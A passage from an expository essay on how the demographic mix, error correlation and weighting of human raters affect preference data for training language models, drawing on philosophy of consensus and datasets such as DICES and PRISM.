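These correlations are invented, although researchers have measured real ones for AI judges. The table assumes that the pipeline leaves the correlation within groups at 0.4. If the pipeline raised that correlation as well, the panels in the right-hand column with several raters from one group would be worth even less.

The effective number of raters describes the precision of an average, but it does not determine how often a unanimous panel is wrong. In the layout example ρ is 0.3, so a very large panel has an effective number of 3.3. If about three independent raters all chose A, the likelihood ratio would be well above ten, but when every rater in a very large panel with the shared layout chooses A, the ratio is 2.3.

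Two panels can have the same accuracy and the same pairwise correlation but provide evidence of very different strength when they agree unanimously. For example, raters might never follow a common cue but find some items harder than others, so that each is right 95% of the time on half the items and 45% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is 70% and ρ is again 0.3, so ten of them are equivalent to 2.7 effective raters, as in the layout example. But if all ten choose A, the likelihood ratio is about 236, compared with 2.6 in that example. Ten raters who err separately will seldom all make the same mistake on a hard item, while the layout can mislead all ten at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that dependence among voters can be too complex for pairwise correlations to capture, and that modelling it well remains a central problem for this kind of theory.

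A precise average can also be inaccurate. If every rater scores every response one point too high, ρ does not change, because it measures only how raters' errors vary together from item to item. Adding raters makes the average more precise but does not remove the extra point.

### From social difference to independent error

Nothing so far shows that people from different backgrounds make different mistakes. For their mistakes to differ, their backgrounds have to expose them to different influences on the particular question, and those influences must not happen to push in the same direction. Which question they are judging matters because, as Stegenga and Menon stress, independence is relative to the hypothesis. Two raters may err independently about drug doses but tend to make the same mistakes about the tone of an apology, so a panel that is diverse enough for one question may not be for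 another.

Diversity helps when raters are equally accurate for different reasons, but the majority may get worse if a developer finds different perspectives only by recruiting less accurate raters. For example, if one rater is right 80% of the time and the developer adds two independent raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 74% of the time. A developer who knew these figures could avoid the loss by giving the most accurate rater more weight.

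Computer simulations suggest how a mixed group can do better. *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2024) simulated juries of 12 that weigh reasons for and against guilt. Each run has a pool of 100 reasons of varying strength, and the correct verdict is the one the whole pool favours. Each juror starts with 15 reasons. At each step, a randomly chosen juror states one reason, and the others add it to what they know. The trial ends when all 12 agree.

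The jurors come in two types, who start out knowing different reasons. In the most extreme version, one type knows only reasons for guilt and the other only reasons for innocence. These juries did no better than chance unless each type filled at least a quarter of the seats, and they did best when the types were equally represented. The advantage of mixed juries shrank when the types also had some reasons in common, or when each type knew some reasons for both sides. When the types knew different reasons but neither leaned towards a verdict, a mixed jury did only slightly better, because its members repeated one another less. *How Diversity Helps Jury Decisions*, a later chapter by Grim, Singer and colleagues on the same model, reports that when the case for one verdict is strong, juries do very well with only a quarter of their members from the better-informed group.

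The model gives stronger support for diversity of information than for diversity of background. Grim and colleagues say their results most clearly concern differences in what people are sensitive to, a form of cognitive diversity. They think social identity sometimes tracks these differences, an assumption that also fits standpoint theory. Their example is that Black and non-Black people differ in how they perceive police bias. The simulation can't show how often identity tracks such differences, which is an empirical question.

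The simulated jurors also talk to one another, which most raters don't do. In the starkest version, with six jurors of each type, a vote taken before anyone spoke would be tied, because the six who know only reasons for guilt would vote to convict and the other six would vote to acquit. Yet this is the jury that would do best after pooling its reasons. Raters' clicks resemble that first vote. A developer who kept only the items on which both groups agreed would discard the case, even though the two groups together have more information than either has alone.

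Miller (2012), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, an article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, takes a different approach to the same problem. People may agree because they know something, but also because they share a bias or an interest, or because dissent would cost them something. Miller, a philosopher of science, argues that a consensus is likely to rest on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it. He gives three conditions for this, which a group can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

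- *Social calibration*: the members accept the same standards of evidence and the same basic terms, so that they are agreeing about the same thing.
- *Apparent consilience of evidence*: varied lines of evidence all seem to support the conclusion.
- *Social diversity*: the people who agree come from varied social backgrounds.

Miller wrote about scientists, but the conditions apply fairly well to raters. Calibration fails if raters apply different people's standards, as Coyne suspects they do, because their identical votes are then answers to different questions. Calibration can also conflict with independence, since instructions that teach everyone the same standard may include the same worked examples, and one bad example could mislead every rater. Miller's account suggests that both problems can be avoided, because people can share a standard without sharing an interpretation. Physicists,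 for example, use the same mathematics for quantum mechanics but disagree about what it means. A developer could similarly define the question carefully without hinting at which kinds of answer should win.

The condition about evidence is harder to check for raters than for scientists, because a click does not show how the rater reached a decision. Even apparently varied evidence can have a common weakness. Stegenga and Menon describe how biologists in the 1950s and 1960s reported a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. The biologists saw it under both light and electron microscopes and after several kinds of chemical treatment. Most biologists now think it was an artefact of the preparation technique that all the observations relied on, even though the microscopes worked on different principles.

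Such a bottleneck makes agreement weaker evidence, but the conclusion may still be true and have other support. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty used six kinds of test to argue that DNA was the substance that could pass heritable traits between bacteria. Critics objected that all six tests relied on the same purified sample, which might still have contained a little protein. The objection was reasonable, but the conclusion was correct.

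Social diversity therefore cannot replace varied evidence, since people from different groups may use the same methods and rely on the same facts. Miller also denies that varied evidence can replace social diversity. He imagines several kinds of study that share no obvious flaw and all find that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Tobacco companies then turn out to have funded every one of them. Knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement, and the consensus lacks researchers without ties to the industry. Miller compares social diversity to randomisation in a clinical trial, which protects against unforeseen influences as well as expected ones.

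People from different backgrounds can still agree on a wrong answer if their separate biases all favour it. From the mid-1950s, doctors agreed for about thirty years that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when bacteria were responsible. Miller finds several separate reasons why the mistake lasted. An eminent scientist had published an influential paper against the bacterial theory, whose supporters had much lower status. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in stomach acid. And drug companies had no interest in replacing patented antacids, which patients took continuously, with a single course of antibiotics. A varied panel of physiologists, drug company staff and admirers of the eminent scientist would have agreed unanimously on the wrong cause.

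Miller uses the case against Aviezer Tucker, who argues that a large group without a common bias is very unlikely to agree by accident. Tucker reasons that the probabilities of each subgroup's bias leading to the same view have to be multiplied, and the product soon becomes tiny. Miller replies that the individual probabilities may be high, and that people usually call something a consensus long before everybody agrees. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of holding a view, all 100 will hold it only 0.6% of the time, but at least 90 will hold it 99% of the time. The same reply applies to a developer who counts 90% approval as agreement, because raters can easily reach that level on a wrong answer if each group has its own strong reason to favour it.

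### Hudson's case against convergence

The most sweeping recent objection is in Hudson's *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science* (2026), which concludes that using diverse procedures to reach the same result has no epistemic advantage. If this is right, a developer gains nothing by asking raters from different backgrounds the same factual question.

The probability argument requires only that each procedure do better than chance and be independent of the others given the truth. Part of Hudson's case is that repeating an experiment with some trivial change will always meet these conditions. A scientist could then raise confidence in a result to its upper limit just by running nearly the same experiment again and again, which is absurd. The argument would also give diverse procedures no special value, since nearly identical ones would do just as well.

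The argument is wrong to treat near-copies as independent given the truth. Suppose someone who weighs 70 kilograms steps onto a faulty bathroom scale and it shows 73. Even though we know the true weight, the first reading tells us that the second will probably be 73 too. The readings share a fault, so we cannot simply multiply their likelihood ratios. Similarly, the same layout could mislead all the raters who saw it. After three votes for A, a fourth rater who saw that layout lowered the ratio slightly, while the listener more than doubled it. The two were equally accurate, so the difference came only from what could mislead them.

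Hudson considers both common causes and the repair that Dietrich and Spiekermann offer. He objects that once we hold all the common causes fixed, we can no longer assume that the procedures do better than chance. He is right, and this is why the revised theorem has a ceiling. But diversity can still add something even if there is a limit on what convergence can establish.

Hudson's examples of convergence on falsehoods are more troubling. In one, three people in the sixteenth century believe, for different reasons, that the sun goes round the earth. One trusts the Church, another has found fault with Copernicus's arguments, and the third has read the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. Hudson also responds to the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who held that if several witnesses report the same licence plate, the best explanation is that they saw it correctly. Hudson imagines ten witnesses with good eyesight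 who see a plate from different angles and report the same number. All ten are wrong because it is a trick plate on which the driver can change the characters.

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, which came out before Hudson's article, offers a good reply to both examples. It argues that evidence is usefully diverse when each new test can rule out an explanation that the earlier tests could not. Schupbach's main case is the jittering of tiny particles in water, which the botanist Robert Brown noticed in pollen in 1827. Brown wondered whether the unusual shape of the grains caused the motion, so he tried pollen from other plants. He then tried powdered minerals, because the motion might have been a sign of life. Most of these experiments were nearly identical, and changing the material was useful only because each change ruled out a rival explanation. Schupbach thinks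 this is why probabilistic independence is a poor general account of diversity in science, since experiments that share a microscope, a container and a method can still usefully differ in one respect.

On this view, ten witnesses at different angles lack the kind of diversity that matters, because changing the angle can rule out a reflection or a poor line of sight but not a trick plate. A police officer who looks up the car's registration could rule out a trick plate. The three believers in an earth-centred universe also lack this diversity, since none of them had made an observation that would have come out differently if the earth moved. Hudson's remedy is to add Galileo's observations of Venus and of Jupiter's moons, which did not fit the earth-centred picture. So in practice, Hudson and Schupbach recommend much the same thing.

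Two other works support this reply. Kuorikoski and Marchionni's *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena* defends the use of multiple sources as a way to control for the likely errors and biases of each one. Claveau's *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013) shows that the value of varied evidence depends on how unreliable sources fail. An earlier mathematical model seemed to undermine that value, but it treated unreliable sources as answering at random. If they are systematically biased instead, varied evidence regains its value, although the result becomes more complicated when sources are only partly independent. Raters who all favour a polished layout seem better modelled as biased sources.

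On Schupbach's account, a developer would ask what else could explain the raters' agreement, rather than how different the raters are. If American raters all prefer an answer about tipping in restaurants, their shared customs are an obvious rival explanation, and raters from Japan could help rule it out. If the raters may have preferred the answer because it was longer, raters from Japan who see the same two answers probably won't rule that out. The developer would do better to shorten the answer and ask again, even if the new raters are American too.

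Hudson also proposes that people with different abilities report different properties of a thing, so that their reports can be checked against one another. For example, a sweet taste, a white interior and a crunchy texture together suggest an apple. A developer could apply this to the chatbot's advice on medicines by asking a pharmacist to judge the dose and a patient to judge whether the instructions were clear. Neither would have to vote on which answer was better overall. Coyne similarly advises separating the questions that a single rating combines. Agreement is still needed, because a developer may want a second pharmacist to check the dose, preferably one who learned it from a different source.

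Schupbach's approach lets a developer test only the rival explanations that someone has thought of. Miller's comparison with randomised trials still gives a reason to recruit people with varied histories, because some may happen to be unaffected by a cue that nobody has noticed. This argument is weaker than the one for the listener in the medicines example, where we knew what the cue was and why it could not affect her.

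## How much does a rater's background change the judgement?

Recruiting raters from different backgrounds reduces shared mistakes only if background affects how people judge the items. Researchers have studied this mainly for safety and offensive language, where they expected background to matter. They often find that groups differ on average, but a rater's demographics are usually a poor predictor of how they will rate a particular text.

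### Two datasets built to compare raters

Most rating projects collect three to five ratings per item, too few to compare groups. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In the larger part, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, giving each one 60 to 70 ratings. In the smaller part, DICES-350, 123 Americans judged all 350 conversations on 16 safety questions covering harm, unfair bias, misinformation and politics. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic groups. They removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104.

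*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) includes an example from this data. A user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. 70% of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racial violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to the subject.

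PRISM covers many more countries but has fewer repeated ratings. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries. Participants answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI, then held up to six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two on something important to them and two on something controversial. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses. The American and British samples roughly matched the census, but the dataset as a whole is less balanced. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) counts 68.5% of PRISM's raters as White.

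Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the 21 models depended on who was rating. One model ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, another ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a third ranked seven places higher in Africa. But rankings also changed a lot between random samples of 100 people, so some of these regional shifts may be due to chance. The rankings also varied by subject, with one model doing well in controversial conversations and poorly in those where people could talk about anything.

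People from different groups also raised somewhat different subjects. For example, women and non-binary people discussed gender more often than men did. This could make groups seem to disagree about responses when they were asking about different things. The difference in subjects can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because participants who asked nearly identical questions still preferred different answers.

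In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when shown with three others. Kirk and colleagues also simulated small panels choosing one model for everybody. Panels of 100 White Americans chose models that suited the whole population slightly better than those chosen by representative panels of 100, but suited non-White Americans less well.

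*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) found larger differences by age than by ethnicity or politics. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. But rank is a crude measure, because a small change in opinion can move a model several places if its competitors are close.

### How much of the variation lies between groups?

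To measure the effect of a rater's background, researchers have to separate it from the effects of the item and the individual rater. Homan and colleagues did this with a statistical model of all the DICES ratings, which came from 252 raters. The model's estimates of how strict each rater was and how unsafe each conversation seemed accounted for 59% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised the figure to 60%.

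Demographics could still explain more than 1% of the variation. If Black raters are stricter on average, for example, a model that already estimates each rater's strictness has captured that difference. Without the individual estimates, demographics and collection phase together accounted for 28% to 30% of the variation. But the phases used different conversations and raters, and ratings differed more between phases than between any demographic groups, so the share for demographics alone must be smaller.

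Most differences in raters' strictness seem to be between individuals within the same group. If demographics explained most of these differences, including them in the statistical model would shrink the remaining spread. On the researchers' scale, the spread was 2.33 without demographics and between 2.25 and 2.46 with them. This comparison is rough, partly because 44 raters did not report their race or ethnicity.

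The item being judged can matter even more than the rater's background. For judgements of whether tweets are sexist, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation to the tweets and the other 8% to demographics and random error. Ethnicity and region had significant effects, while gender and age did not. The 92% seems too high, because the majority verdicts of men and women matched on only 74% of tweets. They should have matched more often if the tweet determined nearly every judgement.

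Findings about groups also depend on whether the analysis allows for individual differences. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed four datasets of ratings of hateful, toxic or offensive language. In two of them, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect on its own once the analysis accounted for each rater's general strictness. One of these two datasets contains 13,036 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, from only 262 people who gave about 50 each. An earlier analysis of it had found differences between demographic groups. An analysis that ignores who gave each rating treats one unusually strict person as 50 separate pieces of evidence about their group. However, the method Maurer and colleagues used shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it could miss modest group differences.

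### Predicting one person's ratings

If background strongly shaped judgement, knowing someone's demographics would help predict their ratings. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 Americans. Their model had a separate component for each rater, and they added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. They compared this with a version that assigned raters to groups at random. The model predicted ratings no better with the real groups than with the random ones. On women's ratings, for example, it scored 62.3 out of 100 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones.

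This was a demanding test because the model had already learned from each person's own ratings. Demographics might still help predict the ratings of a person the model has never seen. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a language model on 147,297 ratings from five datasets, including DICES-350, and evaluating it on new raters. Adding a rater's age, gender, race and education to the text barely improved the model's predictions.

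Demographic information helped the model slightly with raters whose other ratings were in the training data, but an identification number helped much more. Most of the gain from demographics came from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data, which the model had apparently used to identify them. All the raters were American, so the study doesn't show whether country of residence would have helped.

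*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on a partly different set of tasks. Demographics did little to help predict a person's ratings, except in a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. A sample of the person's earlier ratings helped far more. The researchers also had an AI model turn those ratings into a short written description of the person's values. In the DICES data, sorting raters into just two groups by these descriptions kept 60% of the useful information about how they would rate. With eight groups, predictions were about as good as with a separate description for each person. So the DICES raters do seem to fall into a few groups, but not the ones their demographics would suggest. The study's PRISM results were too noisy to support strong conclusions.

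Deng and colleagues analysed eight datasets and found that characteristics such as age, income and politics explained only a limited part of the variation between raters, according to *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025). Meta's Community Alignment project, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), found that even people within the United States differ widely in the values they prefer in responses.

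### How groups can differ when most variation is within them

In the lynching conversation, Black and White raters differed greatly as groups, but race was still a poor predictor of each rater's answer. Of the 48 Black and White raters, 25 called the conversation unsafe, so guessing "unsafe" for everyone would be right 52% of the time. Guessing "unsafe" only for Black raters would be right 67% of the time, but still wrong for a third of them all. Race accounts for about 11% of the variation in their answers, even though the researchers chose this conversation to illustrate a racial difference.

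Smaller differences between groups are much less useful for predicting an individual's judgement. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another, equally large group object to a response. With a thousand raters in each group, a statistical test would easily detect the difference, but group membership would account for only 1% of the variation in judgements. Guessing a rater's judgement from their group would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Expecting individuals to behave like the average of their group is called the *ecological fallacy*, a term Orlikowski and colleagues used in the title of their 2023 paper.

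Group differences can also cancel out when researchers average over many items. Younger raters were more likely to object across all the DICES conversations, but 67% of the oldest raters called the lynching conversation unsafe, compared with 55% of the youngest. In one of the datasets Maurer and colleagues studied, women seemed to react more strongly than men to slurs about prostitution. A model that includes only a general difference between men and women could miss this.

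Averaging ratings across people can also hide differences between groups. Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race or gender alone. When they combined the two, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. In Maurer and colleagues' hate-speech data, older raters gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives but higher ratings among liberals.

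*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found the same pattern in safety ratings of AI-generated images. It divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio of 1 means members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.04 for women and 1.03 for Generation Z, but 1.38 for Black members of Generation Z.

Findings about combined groups need more caution because the groups are small and there are many of them to test. Homan and colleagues estimate that Indigenous raters without a college education had about three times the odds of White raters of calling a conversation unsafe. But the dataset contains only ten Indigenous raters, and the plausible range for this estimate is 0.8 to almost 16. To test whether such effects recur, Maurer and colleagues split the 4,309 raters of one dataset into two demographically similar halves, and only about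 half of the effects appeared in both. A developer who repeats a study with a new panel of the same make-up may therefore find different group effects.

### What raters disagree about

Some disagreement has more to do with the prompt and the responses than with who the raters are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets of preferences between chatbot responses. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into four classes:

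| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Task:** the prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| **Style:** length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| **Style:** format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| **Style:** taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| **Style:** technical level | 10% | 10% |
| **Refusals:** safety | 16% | 0% |
| **Refusals:** what the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
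| **Refusals:** one response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| **Refusals:** both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| **Errors:** false or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement on a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the table, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text and sorted only pairs on which raters disagreed. Most pairs probably differ in length or format, including those on which raters agree. If two raters disagreed because one clicked carelessly, a reader could still attribute the disagreement to a difference in style.

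The taxonomy shows that raters on a demographically varied panel may not differ in the ways that affect their judgements. People of any age or nationality may prefer a short answer. Zhang and colleagues classified pairs rather than people, so their study can't show whether preference for length varies with demographics. If the prompt is ambiguous, clarifying it may help the developer more than recruiting different raters.

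Reward models can miss disagreement among raters altogether. Zhang and colleagues trained one on MultiPref's majority labels. On average, it gave the response it scored higher a probability of 79% when raters agreed and 80% when they disagreed.

### Different averages or different mistakes

Even a large difference between groups does not show that their errors are independent. Suppose two raters from different groups judge 100 answers as right or wrong. The first misjudges answers 1 to 20, and the second misjudges answers 1 to 30. Their error rates differ, but the second rater repeats all of the first's mistakes. They agree on 90 answers and are wrong about 20 of them, and the correlation between their errors is 0.76.

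If the second rater instead misjudges answers 21 to 40, the two raters have the same error rate but never make the same mistake. They agree on 60 answers and are right about all of them, and their error correlation is −0.25. Agreement between the two makes a wrong verdict less likely only in this case. A study that compared average error rates would find a difference in the first case and none in the second.

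None of these studies calculates error correlations within and between groups. Most compare average ratings or test how well demographics predict ratings. Homan and colleagues, for example, estimate how strict each rater is overall, but not whether two raters tend to be wrong about the same conversations. Differences that depend on the item, such as women's reaction to certain slurs, are more relevant because they suggest that groups may notice different problems. But without correct answers, we can't tell which group is mistaken.

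The agreement ratios in *Whose View of Safety?* give an indirect clue. If two raters choose between two verdicts and are each wrong with probability p, then

P(they agree) = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ),

where ρ is their error correlation. For equally accurate raters, more agreement therefore means more shared error. Suppose, as before, that ρ is 0.4 within groups and 0.1 between them. If everyone is right 70% of the time, raters will agree on 75% of items within groups and 62% between them. After correction for chance, assuming that both verdicts are equally common, agreement within groups is about twice as high as agreement between them. If everyone is right 80% of the time, it is about 1.5 times as high.

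The ratios of 1.03 for Generation Z and 1.04 for women are far below either figure. They give little reason to think that mixing men and women, or young and old, would remove much shared error from ratings of this kind. The ratio of 1.38 for Black members of Generation Z is more promising. The comparison is rough because real groups may differ in accuracy and people can reasonably disagree about which images are safe.

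*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) comes closer to measuring errors, by comparing each group's ratings of AI-generated images with experts' ratings. This shows how often a group disagrees with the experts, but not whether two groups disagree with them on the same images. The experts are also an imperfect standard, since on average only about four out of five gave the same rating.

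To measure error correlation, researchers need several raters from each group to judge the same items, a record of each person's answers, and correct answers that don't come from the raters. PRISM doesn't meet these requirements, because participants wrote their own prompts and mostly discussed matters with no agreed answer. DICES-350 comes much closer, because all 104 remaining raters judged the same 350 conversations and a trust and safety expert labelled each one. Anyone could use the public data to calculate how often both raters in each of the 5,356 possible pairs disagreed with the expert on the same conversation.

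The result would depend on treating one expert's opinion as the truth on questions that are partly about values. It might also overstate how much raters' errors overlap, because Homan and colleagues report that unusually frequent disagreement with other raters was one sign used to identify unreliable raters for removal. A better test would ask everyone factual questions with known answers and keep careful raters in the data however often they disagreed with the rest.

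## How can raters be sampled and weighted across groups?

A rater's demographics poorly predict how they will judge a particular response, but when groups differ on average, the mix of raters can still change which response the majority prefers. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another prefer response A to response B, and each group makes up half the population. Then 45% of the population prefers A. If 80% of the raters come from the first group, about 54% of the raters will choose A, and the reward model will learn to favour A even though most of the population prefers B.

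A developer can correct this by recruiting different people, giving some people's ratings more weight, or training the language model for something other than the average rating.

### Quotas and post-stratification

The simplest method is a quota, a number of raters to recruit from each group. In the example, the developer would hire 50 people from each. A developer who already has the ratings can use *post-stratification*, a technique from survey research that gives each rater the weight

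w = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample.

If each group makes up half the population but 100 raters are split 80/20, each rater in the larger group gets a weight of 0.625 (0.5/0.8) and each rater in the smaller group gets 2.5 (0.5/0.2). The weighted share of ratings that prefer A is then 45%, as in the population. To train a reward model this way, developers multiply the loss on each rating by the rater's weight. The best-fitting difference in reward between A and B moves from 0.16 in A's favour to 0.20 in B's favour.

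Weighting has a cost. Twenty people now supply half the total weight, so their individual quirks matter more. Survey statisticians estimate the number of unweighted raters who would give an equally precise average as

(Σw)² / Σw².

Here the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 156.25, so the sample is equivalent to 10,000/156.25, or 64, unweighted raters. This number falls quickly as the sample becomes more lopsided. With a 95/5 split, 100 raters would be equivalent to only 19.

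This formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, which is reasonable when the target is the population's opinion and the raters are a random sample of each group. For a question of fact, errors may correlate within groups, and weighting can then make the average more precise. With the invented correlations used earlier, 0.4 within a group and 0.1 between groups, the 80/20 panel is as precise as 3.2 independent raters without weights and 3.9 with them. Weighting helps here because the 80 people in the larger group tend to make the same mistakes.

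Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested post-stratification in a simulation. They took 3,000 tweets that people had rated for offensiveness and simulated two equally common types of rater, one more likely to call a tweet offensive. They then trained a classifier on nine ratings per tweet, six of them from the less sensitive type. Ratings from that type had a weight of 0.75 and the others had a weight of 1.5, twice as much, so the researchers applied the weights by duplicating every rating from the more sensitive type.

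The classifier's estimates of how many people would object became about as accurate as those of a classifier trained on a balanced panel. Its yes-or-no answers hardly improved, because a small change in an estimate changes the answer only when opinion is almost evenly split. A reward model learns from the size of a majority as well as its direction, so it could benefit from weighting even where the preferred response stays the same. Duplication helped with hate speech, which was rare in the data, only on tweets that divided the raters.

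Eckman and colleagues also knew which type each simulated rater belonged to, whereas a developer usually knows only raters' demographics. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) describes an earlier simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. Weighting can correct the share of young women in a sample, for example, but not for differences between the young women who signed up and those who didn't. People who take on rating work may well differ from others in the same demographic group.

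Full post-stratification on several characteristics needs a weight for every combination, such as women over 65 in one province, and it can't weight a combination that is missing from the sample. *Raking* avoids this by reweighting the sample to match the population on one characteristic, then the next, and repeating until all of them match. It gets the share of women and the share of over-65s right, but not necessarily the share of women over 65.

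### A panel chosen by lottery

Citizens' assemblies face a similar problem when they choose a representative panel from an unrepresentative pool of volunteers, and they solve it with a lottery that uses quotas. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) adapts this solution to training language models, in a method called Democratic Preference Optimization.

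In one study, researchers selected a panel to represent US adults from 1,394 people in PRISM, an international dataset of scored conversations. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, aiming to bring each category within 10% of its share of the population. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

Many different panels of 145 people would be acceptable, so an algorithm assigns each panel a probability of being chosen. It makes the lowest chance of selection for any person in the pool as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. People who match on all seven characteristics get the same chance. Someone from a category that is scarce in the pool but common in the population will have a high chance.

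The developer can then train in two ways. The *hard panel* method draws one panel and discards everyone else's ratings. The *soft panel* method keeps all the ratings and weights each rater by their chance of selection, pᵢ. If Lᵢ is the average training loss on rater i's comparisons, the two losses are

hard = (1/145) × sum of Lᵢ over the panel,

soft = (1/145) × sum of pᵢLᵢ over the whole pool.

Averaging each rater's comparisons before combining raters keeps people who rate a lot from dominating the result. This would have mattered in Anthropic's early dataset, where a few people produced most of the data.

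The soft loss equals the average of the hard loss over all possible draws of the lottery. Suppose a pool has one woman and two men, and a panel must contain one woman and one man. The woman is always selected, and each man has a chance of one half. The two possible panels have losses of (L_woman + L_man1)/2 and (L_woman + L_man2)/2. Their average is L_woman/2 + L_man1/4 + L_man2/4, which gives the woman twice the weight of each man because she is twice as likely to be selected. The same reasoning works for any lottery, because rater i appears in a fraction pᵢ of the draws.

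Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which adjusts a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, though the weights would work equally well in a reward model's loss. For the test, they used a 75-clause constitution for AI behaviour that about 1,000 US adults had written and voted on in an earlier project. The AI model GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the answers of five versions of each model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the results were:

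| Training data | Raters | Average number of the four rival answers beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own representative US sample | 230 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394, weighted | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM | 1,394, unweighted | 1.93 |
| None (original model) | – | 1.49 |

The order was the same for all three model sizes. In direct comparisons at the largest size, the hard panel's model beat the model trained on all of PRISM 61.8% of the time, while the soft panel's model did so only 52.0% of the time. The soft panel's lead over the unweighted data grew with model size, from 0.04 to 0.08 on the table's scale. The hard panel's lead rose from 0.49 to 0.56, then fell to 0.53 at the largest size.

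The hard and soft panels aim at the same demographic balance, yet the hard panel's lead over the soft panel was six times the soft panel's lead over the unweighted data, so something other than balance must explain most of the hard panel's lead. The researchers drew only one hard panel, which may have been a lucky draw. They also gave every model the same number of training steps, which meant about 20 passes through the hard panel's 5,737 comparisons but only two through the full dataset's 57,750. When they shortened training on the smaller datasets until the models had changed by similar amounts, the ranking stayed the same, but the hard panel's model still made about 12 passes. Even the soft panel's small lead might not come from demographic weighting, because the soft panel also corrected for people who rated a lot and the unweighted model did not.

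The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, and 27 from Britain. A British Protestant can fill a quota for Protestants but hold different views from an American Protestant.

A constitution written by the public is a reasonable test if the target is what US adults want from AI, but it doesn't test whether answers are true. GPT-5.2 judged the answers from the hard panel's model closer to principles the public had approved, which can't show whether those answers were more accurate about medicine or history.

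### Predicting the verdict of a chosen jury

Quotas and weights fix the mix of raters once for the whole dataset. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for detecting toxic comments that lets the developer change the mix later, even from one item to the next.

The method trains a model to predict how each individual rater would score a new comment. Like a film recommendation system, the model combines information about the item, the person and the groups the person belongs to. The developer then fills 12 seats, for example with six women and six men. The system picks raters from the dataset who fit the description, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with 100 different sets of jurors and reports the median:

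verdict = median over juries of (ŷ₁ + … + ŷ₁₂)/12,

where ŷ is a juror's predicted score.

The data covered 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each, from 17,280 people. On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard classifier had an average error of 0.90 in predicting an individual's score. The error was 0.81 for a version of the new model that used only raters' groups and 0.61 for the full model, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. The full model's error also differed less between groups. It was 0.65 for Black raters and 0.62 for Asian raters, compared with 1.12 and 0.83 for the standard classifier.

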